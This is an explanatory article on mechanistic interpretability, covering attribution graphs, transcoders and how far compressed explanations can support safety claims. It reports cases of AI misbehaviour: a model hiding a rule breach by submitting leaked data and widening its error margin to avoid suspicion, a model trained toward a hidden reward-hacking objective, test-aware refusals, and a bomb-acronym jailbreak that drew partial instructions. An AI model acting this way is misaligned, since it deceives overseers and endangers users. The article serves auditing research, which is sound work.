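# Compressing mechanistic explanations to a size people can check, and what is lost

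## From a model's computation to a story a person can read

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Developers choose how to train a language model, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers will encode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an interpretability gap, meaning that models can do far more than researchers can explain. The paper links this gap to safety because tests of outward behaviour can miss a model that behaves well only while being trained or tested.

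Researchers can easily record every number a model computes to produce a single word, but the record is too long to be of use to a reader. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the count at billions of operations per word. To produce an explanation that people can check, researchers replace the model's parts with more readable ones, remove those with little effect, group what is left and summarize the result in a few sentences. An explanation is human-checkable when a person can examine every part of it within a stated time. The remainder is everything in the computation that the explanation leaves out, and whether a claim about the model's safety is true can depend on what the remainder contains.

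A capable model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach that answer in two quite different ways. It might have stored a direct association between Dallas and Austin during training, or it might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. An observer cannot tell which happened from the answer alone. Several teams have looked inside different models to find out, using slightly different wordings of the prompt.

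### Features and transcoders

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers process the information at each position using many simple units called neurons.

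Most neurons in a model activate on many unrelated things, so they are hard to use as the parts of an explanation. A neuron that activated for Texas, French verbs and closing brackets, for example, would be little help in explaining the output "Austin". Neurons probably behave this way because models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*).

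Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network that re-describes the activity in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "Dallas" or the state of Texas. Given a vector h of model activity, the auxiliary network computes z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), where f lets no negative values through, and then outputs W_dec z + b_dec. Each entry of z is how active one feature is. Training pulls the output towards a chosen target while keeping most entries of z at zero, so only a few features are active at once. z is often 32 times the length of h or more. Having many features but few active at once encourages each one to specialize.

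The auxiliary network is called a transcoder when h is the input to an MLP layer and the target is that layer's output. It computes the output with features instead of neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. This removes many chains in which near-copies of the same feature pass a signal up through the model one layer at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method described here in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

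Features come without names, so a researcher labels each one by reading the passages of text on which it activates most strongly and a list of the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Features in the early and late layers are the easiest to label. Early ones often track particular words in the prompt. Late ones often promote particular words in the output, and researchers give them labels such as "say Austin" or "say a capital". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label.

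### The replacement model and the attribution graph

Researchers replace all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders and study the resulting replacement model as an imperfect stand-in for the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. This is one measure of fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches the original model's computation, and other measures give different figures.

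For any single prompt, the researchers can correct the stand-in so that its output exactly matches the original model's. They compute the part of the model's activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce and add it back as a fixed quantity. Each such correction becomes an error node, which influences the output but has no interpretation. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models compute "Austin" in the same way.

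An attribution graph is a map of this repaired stand-in at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Its edges are the direct effects between them. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature: the edge between them is 1.5. Because the researchers have frozen attention and the model's internal rescaling, these contributions simply add up, and a feature's total input is the sum of the edges that lead into it. A reader can start at the output, look up which nodes contributed most, look up what contributed to those, and continue back until the trail reaches the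 prompt. It may also stop at an error node, since error nodes have no incoming edges.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information attention moved between positions, but not why it moved that information rather than something else. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, correctly picking option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that activates on the tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model singled out 1945. A group called OpenMOSS has since extended the method with nodes for attention. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)*, on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, shows a version of the Dallas graph that includes these nodes. The site offers the extended graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The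 standard graph also omits inactive features by default, so if one feature matters because another has suppressed it, neither the feature nor its suppression appears.

### The Dallas prompt, from graph to story

Even for a prompt this short, the full graph is too large to inspect, so researchers prune it. An algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths, then removes the nodes and edges that score below a threshold the researchers choose. The remaining subgraph is a candidate circuit, which someone claims accounts for the behaviour.

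The pruned graph still contains many features that play nearly the same role. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they found several features related to Texas. They grouped these into a supernode labelled "Texas". A supernode is a set of nodes that the researcher treats as one because they play a similar role on a particular prompt. One of the Texas features activates on text about law and government in the state, but they included it because its legal side has no bearing on the capital. On a question about a Texas statute, the same feature might belong in a different group. The researchers want the members of a supernode to reinforce one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Within those limits the grouping is a matter of judgement, although researchers have begun to automate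 it.

The finished diagram for the Dallas prompt has a handful of boxes. "Capital" promotes "say a capital", which promotes "say Austin". "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which also promotes "say Austin". "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the probability of "Austin" directly as well as through "say Austin". The graph also contains positive connections straight from "Dallas" features to "Austin", without passing through "Texas".

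All of this describes the stand-in. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers use interventions, in which they change an activation inside it and observe the effect. Lindsey and colleagues set each supernode in turn to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

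In the most striking test, the researchers traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and collected the features that made up its "California" group. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places other than U.S. states, though some of those required activating the new features more strongly.

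This is good evidence that an intermediate Texas step exists and affects the answer. The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not have drawn the boxes to fit the results. But the evidence is coarser than the diagram. Their technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features below that layer automatically agree with the graph's direct effects. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually intervened on whole groups, checked only the direction of the effect, and picked the layer where the effect was largest. Each edge in the graph implies a numerical prediction, and experiments of this kind leave most of those predictions untested.

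In a 2025 joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features, and it also has shortcut paths from Dallas straight to Austin. The researchers describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model arrived at Austin on this prompt, but it does not directly show how the model stores facts about capitals in general.

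The last step is the story, the short account that a reader receives after the pruning and grouping. For a general audience, Anthropic wrote that the model combines two independent facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The company's technical paper, published the same day, concludes that genuine two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. The story leaves out the shortcut. This omission matters little for a question about Texas, but someone who read only the story would expect the answer to depend entirely on the Texas step, and the graph gives reason to doubt that.

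### How much is left at each stage

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives counts for the later stages, from graphs of Gemma-2-2B on prompts that include the Dallas prompt. The figures below come from different models and prompts, so they give orders of magnitude and do not follow one graph through every stage.

| Stage | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | All neurons and attention layers | Billions of computations per word |
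| Replacement model | Features in place of MLP neurons, original attention | Up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku; on the order of a hundred active per token |
| Full attribution graph | Active features, tokens, error nodes, outputs and their direct effects | Up to millions of edges, even for short prompts |
| Pruned graph | The nodes and edges with most influence on the output | Often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges; 42 features for the Dallas prompt after heavy pruning |
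| Supernode diagram | Labelled groups and the arrows between them | On average 6.6 groups covering 33.7 features, in 15 diagrams that people annotated |
| Story | A verbal account | A few sentences |

The number of edges jumps to millions because features can form so many pairs. In the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active on each token. Ten tokens, about the length of the Dallas prompt, would have about 2,350 active features, which form more than two million pairs. With the researchers' default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

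Most of the reduction from pruned graph to diagram appears to come from leaving features out. At the pruning level Patel and colleagues used to compare with human annotators, a graph has about 585 features, and the human diagrams cover about 34 of them, or one in seventeen. Merging those 34 into six or seven boxes is a small reduction by comparison.

Some of the features left out at this point are needed to produce an answer but do not explain why the model gives that answer rather than another. When a model does a sum, for instance, many active features represent only that the prompt is about mathematics, and many others only make it more likely that the next token is a number of some kind. Ameisen and colleagues leave such features out of their diagrams on purpose, and for that reason they chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams account for. They left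 measuring what a diagram loses to future work. Lindsey and colleagues call their own figures "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

### The hours it takes to read a graph

Software now produces attribution graphs on request. Training the transcoders takes a lot of computing time, but a team only has to do it once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for a cross-layer transcoder with two million features on Gemma-2-2B. Anthropic released the software for open models in May 2025 and, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), invited readers to trace their own prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint post that users had already made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

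Reading the graphs is slower, and someone has to do it afresh for each one. According to the team that studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a trained reader can sometimes pick out the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Follow-up experiments can take longer, and the estimate applies to prompts on which the method works. Patel and colleagues cite this passage when they say that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, which is a somewhat stronger claim. In March 2025, Anthropic put the effort at "a few hours" even for prompts of only tens of words. These are the impressions of people who know the tools well, and an outside auditor would probably need more time.

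Each graph explains the model's output at a single token position. A few hours is a reasonable time to spend on a one-word answer, but for a thousand-token response, with a graph for every token at one to two hours each, the reading alone would take an auditor 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The upper figure is about a year of full-time work. Neighbouring tokens surely share much of their computation, so the total might be lower. But Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input, so graphs for later tokens would be larger than those behind these estimates.

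For many prompts the effort also fails to produce an explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they caution that the figure is hard to pin down. They chose the prompts themselves and judged which insights were satisfying. The Dallas prompt is one of the successes. The researchers say that their published cases are successes and a biased sample, and that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

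Anyone who bases a safety claim on an explanation like this one therefore has to ask what compression removed and whether any of it would have changed the conclusion. The Dallas story left out a shortcut, which somebody noticed only because they could compare the story with the fuller graph. A second question is how quickly explanations grow as tasks get harder, inputs get longer and models get larger, since a method that takes hours for ten tokens may be impractical for ten thousand. A third is whether people can verify a claim about a model when nobody reads the whole explanation behind it.

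## Which safety claims an explanation can support, and how much detail each needs

The Dallas explanation omits a shortcut. This doesn't undermine the claim that the model uses a Texas step, but the shortcut would make it false to claim that the model uses nothing else. An auditor therefore has to decide which claim an explanation needs to support before deciding how much of it to cut.

Suppose a tester asks a model for bomb-making instructions and the model refuses. The tester traces the refusal and wants to write one sentence about it in a safety report. The sentence could make any of four kinds of claim:

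- A presence claim is that a certain mechanism operates on this prompt. For example, features that respond to dangerous requests help to produce the refusal.
- A majority claim is that the mechanism accounts for most of the output. For example, most of the refusal comes from those features.
- An absence claim is that nothing else of a given kind contributes. For example, no feature that responds to signs of a test plays any part.
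- A universal claim is that the model behaves this way on all inputs of a class. For example, the model refuses every request for bomb-making instructions.

The absence claim in this example matters because a model that refuses only when it recognizes a test might help a real user.

A small explanation can establish a presence claim because one example is enough. The "Sacramento" swap showed that the Texas features affect the answer, and the researchers could run it without understanding the rest of the graph. Absence claims are harder because they require a complete search, just as proving that a building has no gas leak requires checking every pipe.

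### A refusal with 80% of the influence explained

Suppose the tester's explanation covers 80% of the measured influence on the refusal. Some nodes push the model towards refusing and others towards complying. Suppose also that the measure counts only the size of each push, not its direction, that the sizes add up to 100 units, and that the model refuses when the pushes towards refusing total more than those towards complying. The table gives invented figures for two refusals that fit this description.

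| | Explained, towards refusal | Explained, towards compliance | Unexplained, towards refusal | Unexplained, towards compliance | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A | 70 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 64 for refusal |
| Refusal B | 38 | 42 | 17 | 3 | 10 for refusal |

The explanations of refusals A and B each cover 80% of the influence. In refusal A, the explained part favours refusal by 60 units, and the unexplained part hardly changes that. In refusal B, the explained part favours compliance by 4 units, and the model refuses only because of the unexplained part.

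The missing 20% can't overturn the presence claim in either case. If the tester suppresses the dangerous-request features and the model becomes less likely to refuse, those features contribute to refusal, even if others do too. The missing part might show that they depend on some other feature, which would make the explanation longer but not false. The presence claim is more likely to fail because of a mistake in the explained part, such as a wrong label or an intervention so strong that it puts the model in a state it would never reach on its own. The intervention is what supports the claim, so the support would be just as strong if the explanation covered only 20% of the influence.

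The majority claim is true of both refusals if "most" refers to influence, because 80 is most of 100. It would still mislead a reader about refusal B, because the reader would expect the explained part to produce a refusal. Barez and colleagues describe two tests that are closer to how a reader would understand the claim. A necessity score is the fraction of the behaviour that disappears when researchers disable the mechanism, and a sufficiency score is the fraction that remains when they disable everything else.

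The sufficiency and necessity scores can both be far from the influence share. Suppose a refusal feature activates only when its input exceeds 90 units, and its activity equals the excess. Its activity is 10 with all 100 units of input, but zero with only the 80 units that the explanation covers. The explanation then covers 80% of the influence but has a sufficiency score of 0. The necessity score can make an important mechanism look unimportant, because a backup pathway may take over when researchers disable the main one.

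The absence claim has much weaker support, because the missing 20% could contain an entire mechanism for recognizing tests. Such a mechanism could supply up to 17 units in refusal B, where the model would comply without them, but at most 12 in refusal A, where the model would refuse anyway. The tester who traced refusal A can therefore make only the weaker claim that nothing in the unexplained part decided the outcome on this prompt. Even this claim assumes that the pushes simply add up, which thresholds and changes in attention can prevent.

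Barez and colleagues give a starker hypothetical case, in which someone reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. They recommend specifying which part was examined, for instance by reporting that no such circuit appeared among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores. They also point out that features with harmless-looking descriptions can contribute to deceptive behaviour. Searching the explained part by label alone could miss these features.

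Even an explanation that covered 100% of the influence would not be enough to support the universal claim, because it would describe only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a direct request for bomb-making instructions. The words "make" and "bomb" jointly activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for harmful requests and led to a refusal. But when the researchers gave the model a phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and told it to put the letters together and explain how to make one, it wrote the word and started to give instructions before stopping at the next sentence.

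The graph for the second prompt suggests that the model assembled the word from separate letters and never represented the whole word before writing it. After the model wrote "BOMB", two features that might have led to a refusal were only about 30% and 10% as active as they had been at their peak on the direct request. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, at ten times the level it later reached naturally, the model could refuse immediately. The refusal mechanism still worked, but this prompt didn't trigger it in time, and a reader could not have predicted that from the first graph.

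An influence share divides up the causes of one output, so a share of 80% also doesn't mean a 20% chance that the explanation is wrong. An error rate is a frequency across many explanations. To estimate it, an auditor would have to collect, say, 200 explanations that each cover 80% of the influence and check by an independent method how often the claim was false. The claim that test recognition was absent could be false in none of them, if the missing part always consisted of features for English grammar, or in all of them, if the model relied on a feature for test recognition that the transcoder had never learned. The missing part is not a random sample of the whole, because it contains whatever the transcoder failed to learn and whatever had too little influence to survive pruning.

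### Whether more detail makes an explanation better

Philosophers have long argued about whether leaving out detail makes an explanation worse. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red, including a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so Yablo prefers to call the redness the cause. He calls this proportionality, meaning that a cause should include what made the difference and as little else as possible.

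In the refusal example, the exact activity of forty features is the specific description, like scarlet, and "the request was dangerous" is the general one, like red. Whether "dangerous" is the right level depends on what else the model refuses. If it refuses questions about bombs but answers questions about poisons, "dangerous" is too broad. The prompt with the hidden word shows that "the request concerned a bomb" is also too broad, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had written the word and still continued. So proportionality favours a short description, but finding the right one takes evidence from other prompts.

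James Woodward restated the idea in terms of interventions in *Causation in Biology* (2010). On his account, a good description of a cause conveys only how the effect would change if the cause were different. In later work he added that details can be ignored if, once the higher-level description is fixed, changing them further makes no difference to the effect. An auditor can test this. Suppose twelve features make up a "dangerous request" group with a total activity of 30. The auditor keeps the total at 30 and moves activity from some members to others. If the model stays equally likely to refuse under every split, one box in a diagram can stand for all twelve features. If the model complies under one of the splits, the box leaves out a detail that affects refusal. Passing the test would support using a simple diagram for a presence or majority claim about this refusal, but the twelve features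 could still behave differently on another prompt.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant facts improve an explanation of a mechanism. They are replying to critics who take them to believe that every added fact does. They say relevance depends on the contrast being explained, meaning why one thing happened rather than another. For example, features that determine whether a refusal begins with "I" or "However" are relevant to why the model used that wording, but not to why it refused rather than complied.

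An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows how hard this rule can be to apply. When Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped itself in the middle of the bomb instructions, it began the new sentence with "However", and features that respond to the start of a sentence promoted that word. When the researchers switched those features off while holding attention fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly, which suggested that the features affected only the wording. When they let attention change too, the model went on complying. The features therefore also affected whether it refused, through changes in attention that the graph leaves out.

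A team at OpenAI studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. The researchers sampled good and bad continuations of the same text and looked for features whose attributions differed between the two sets. They then steered the model with those features to test separately whether the features cause the behaviour. This is a sensible way to decide which details to keep for a presence claim. It helps less with an absence claim, because the comparison misses features that contribute equally to good and bad continuations.

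Yablo, Woodward, and Craver and Kaplan would all let an auditor drop details that make no difference to the question, but none of them offers a way to know in advance which details those are. This gap is serious for an absence claim, because an absence claim is a claim that certain details make no difference.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, approach the problem by listing properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They were prompted by a case in which two teams studied the same task and produced explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other. (Barez and colleagues report that later work found both incomplete and proposed a broader account.) One of the properties is accuracy, the probability that an explanation E gives to the data already observed. Another is simplicity, which they measure by counting the parts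 of an explanation, the bits needed to describe it, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. They combine the two in a score,

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is accuracy and k(E) is complexity. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit would raise its score.

Suppose the tester considers adding a box for test recognition to the explanation of the refusal, and describing the box takes 10 bits. With logarithms to base 2, adding the box raises the score only if it makes the observed data more than 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as probable. The box can't do that if every observation comes from an obvious safety test, because the signs of a test are then always present and don't help predict which requests the model refuses. The explanation then scores higher without the detail that the absence claim is about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a separate property,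 fruitfulness, that could expose the mistake. It is how well an explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was written, which here would mean data from real users.

They also judge that circuit explanations do poorly at connecting different observations and at appealing to general laws. This matters for universal claims because a hundred separate explanations of a hundred refusals give little reason to expect the next refusal unless something links them. A proof that covered every input would supply the link, but nobody yet knows how to extend the proofs they discuss to much larger models.

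### The model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden aim. They gave a language model fictional documents about a study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. They trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just the specific habits it was trained in.

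Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using interpretability tools, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. The successful teams made a presence claim, that the model has this objective, and the organizers could check it because they had put the objective there. Since the teams combined several methods, their success doesn't show that internal evidence alone would have been enough.

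Lindsey and colleagues, who knew the objective, traced how it affected the model's answers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features and found one that, in ordinary text, responded almost only to the fictional study or the biases it described. The feature was active in all 100 short questions and statements they formatted as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. They found several related features, then suppressed the whole set on three prompts.

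| Prompt | Biased response | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Name some top law schools | Tells the user to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Name some top law schools | Urges the user to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Name the best soup ingredient in one word | "Chocolate" | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

These results are strong evidence for presence claims about the three prompts. The soup prompt shows how a majority claim can mislead. The pathway from the bias features to "chocolate" was weak, and most of the influence toward that word came from features that respond to recipes in general. Lindsey and colleagues think training gave the model a separate, fixed habit of recommending chocolate. An auditor who kept only the strongest pathways would have reported the habit and missed the objective, even though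 suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer.

The researchers wrote that the model is "thinking" about the biases all the time when it acts as an assistant. This is close to a universal claim, but the evidence is the feature's activity on 100 short prompts, which shows that the feature is widespread but not that the model always uses it. They were much more cautious about claims of absence. They wrote that finding no problem in a model would provide only a "very modest update" against the possibility that the model is dangerous, because their methods could easily have missed a problem.

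### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

AI developers publish system cards describing a model's abilities and safety testing. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic listed attribution graphs among the interpretability tools it had tried in its alignment assessment. The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes several findings about the model's internals that support different kinds of claim.

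Some safety claims concern rare cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and hid it. In one, the model had been told not to read database records containing the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. As it did so, features associated with strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes such features as evidence that early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive".

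The presence claim, that the features were active, is well supported. Claiming that the model was aware goes further, because it depends on what the labels mean and on whether the features influenced what the model did. Anthropic did not report any interventions on this transcript. However, the model's visible reasoning also suggests awareness, since it wrote that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

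Another experiment in the card shows that a feature's label isn't enough to tell what the feature does. Researchers suppressed a feature for unsafe and risky code on a transcript in which the model had hunted for login credentials, and the model pursued its task by ordinary means instead. When they moderately strengthened the same feature, the hunting also declined, but because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad behaviour more common before refusals took over. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and a negative judgement of it. The claim that the feature causes risky behaviour would therefore be true at some strengths and false at others.

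The database case also includes an absence claim. Anthropic reported that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search, and took this as a sign that the search was an accident. Features for cheating did become active later in the same transcript, which strengthens the claim by showing that the method could detect at least some relevant activity there. But according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a web page that summarizes the card's methods, the features came from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The method would have missed an intention to cheat that the model represented elsewhere, or in a form the decomposition never learned.

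Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos Preview recognized tests without mentioning it. The researchers used an activation verbalizer, which turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. After they removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some recognition of a test, most of it unspoken. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign. The researchers found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, so the tool does not report test recognition indiscriminately.

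The 83.0% is still the share of turns in which the tool found nothing, and a second detection method agreed with it only weakly. The tool could also produce false positives. Barez and colleagues warn that a verbalizer may reconstruct the original prompt and make its own inferences from it. A description such as "this appears to be a safety test" might then come from the verbalizer's inference and not from something the model had represented.

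To find out whether recognizing a test affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the relevant representations in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. For misuse, at least, this is evidence against the absence claim that recognizing a test plays no part in refusals.

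The implications for real users are less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two interpretations Anthropic gave of a similar result for that model. The model might be more likely to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests. Or considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case the same protection would work with real users. Mowshowitz comments that finding out which is right shouldn't be very hard. Until somebody does, the result can't support a universal claim about refusals outside tests.

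A finding about what a feature does in one version of a model may not hold in the next. Anthropic had little success tracing changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour during the later stages of training to particular features, partly because the effects of individual features often changed during those stages. An auditor who has shown what a feature does in one version would have to repeat the test on the released version.

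Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a much broader claim, that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Evaluators can support this if it only summarizes what the company's evaluations found. Claiming that no such properties exist would need evidence about inputs nobody tried and computation nobody examined.

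## Measuring the size of an explanation and its fidelity

An auditor who has settled on a claim needs to know how closely the explanation behind it matches the model and how large that explanation is, since someone has to read it. Researchers measure size and fidelity in several ways, and an explanation that looks small or faithful on one measure may not on another.

### Nodes, edges, steps and bits

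The simplest measure of size is the number of nodes, which is roughly the number of labels a reader has to understand. The number of edges grows much faster. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* covers 99 attribution graphs for tasks such as arithmetic, coding and factual recall. The graphs range from 24 to 433 nodes, a factor of 18, and from 82 to 31,265 edges, a factor of about 380. A patient reader could read 433 labels, but checking 31,265 edges at one minute each would take more than 500 hours.

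Another measure is path length, the average number of steps from the input tokens to the output. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs of the same analogy about capital cities. The average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In the second graph, one path included a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first layer.

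The cross-layer graph has shorter paths, which make it easier to follow, but it may be less faithful. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, so it would mislead a reader if the interaction occurs in the original model. Short paths also don't guarantee a small graph. If 400 features all acted directly on the output, the paths would be very short, but a reader would still have 400 labels to read.

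Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an explanation. Specifying which k of a graph's n edges belong to a circuit takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k edges from n. The table applies this formula to a graph of GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The graph has 32,491 edges between the model's attention heads and MLP layers.

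| Edges in the circuit | Share of all edges | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | About 6,400 |
| 4,000 | 12% | About 17,500 |
| 16,000 | 49% | About 32,500 |
| 31,491 | 97% | About 6,400 |

Between the first and third rows, the number of edges grows 16-fold, but the number of bits grows only fivefold. The circuit in the last row has the most edges but takes no more bits to describe than the smallest circuit, because it can be specified by listing the 1,000 edges it leaves out. That circuit would be useless to a person who has to examine every part.

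The bits in the table cover only the list of edges, not labels or weights. Labels complicate the count. Picking one feature out of 30 million takes about 25 bits, so specifying a group of twelve takes up to 300 bits. The label "Texas" is much shorter, but it identifies the group only to someone who already knows which features it covers. Some researchers instead measure the length of a proof about the model, or use surprise accounting, which adds the bits in an explanation to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

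### How length affects readers

Reading time is closer to what an auditor cares about than any of these counts, but measuring it requires experiments with people. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran such experiments with sets of if-then rules in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. The rules described the preferences of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. They had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or say whether it would change if the input were different.

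The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined terms, and how often terms were repeated. People generally took longer with more complex rules, and new terms slowed them most, but their accuracy changed much less.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it weighted those facts or only its prediction. People who saw the two-fact model's weights were best at predicting its output. However, people who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra information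 overloaded them.

Neither study used attribution graphs, and some of the results probably apply to them better than others. New terms are likely to slow readers here too, because every supernode label is a new term. Grouping thirty features into six boxes therefore saves less time than one would expect from the number of boxes, at least for a reader who wants to know what each box means.

The accuracy result is less reassuring for graphs. The rules in the first study fully determined the answers, so anyone who followed them carefully would answer correctly. A pruned graph omits part of the computation, and some of its labels may be wrong, so a reader could understand the graph perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

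The apartment study is more worrying for auditing, because auditors look for the kind of unusual mistake that its participants missed. Trained researchers may do better than members of the public. But a model with eight inputs is tiny compared with a graph of hundreds of features, so overload could be a much bigger problem with the graph.

### Tracing influence through a graph

One way to measure fidelity on the graph itself is to calculate how much of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues start with a matrix A that has a row for each target node and a column for each source node. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same target. Each entry of A is then the share of a target's direct input that comes from one source.

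Multiplying A by itself gives the shares that arrive in exactly two steps, A³ gives those that arrive in three steps, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix,

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards and no path can go round in a loop. Each entry of B adds up every path from one node to another, and the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If a graph has several candidate outputs, the researchers average their rows in B, weighting each by its probability.

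Suppose, for example, that an output takes 0.6 of its input from feature F1 and 0.4 from feature F2. F1 gets all its input from a token. F2 gets half from a token and half from an error node. The influence of the tokens on the output is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8,

and the influence of the error node is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The replacement score is the share that can be traced back to tokens through features, so here it is 0.8.

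Suppose a researcher prunes F2 and counts it as error. Only the path through F1 is left, and the score falls to 0.6. F2 supplied 0.4 of the output's direct input, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, because half of its influence already came from an error node.

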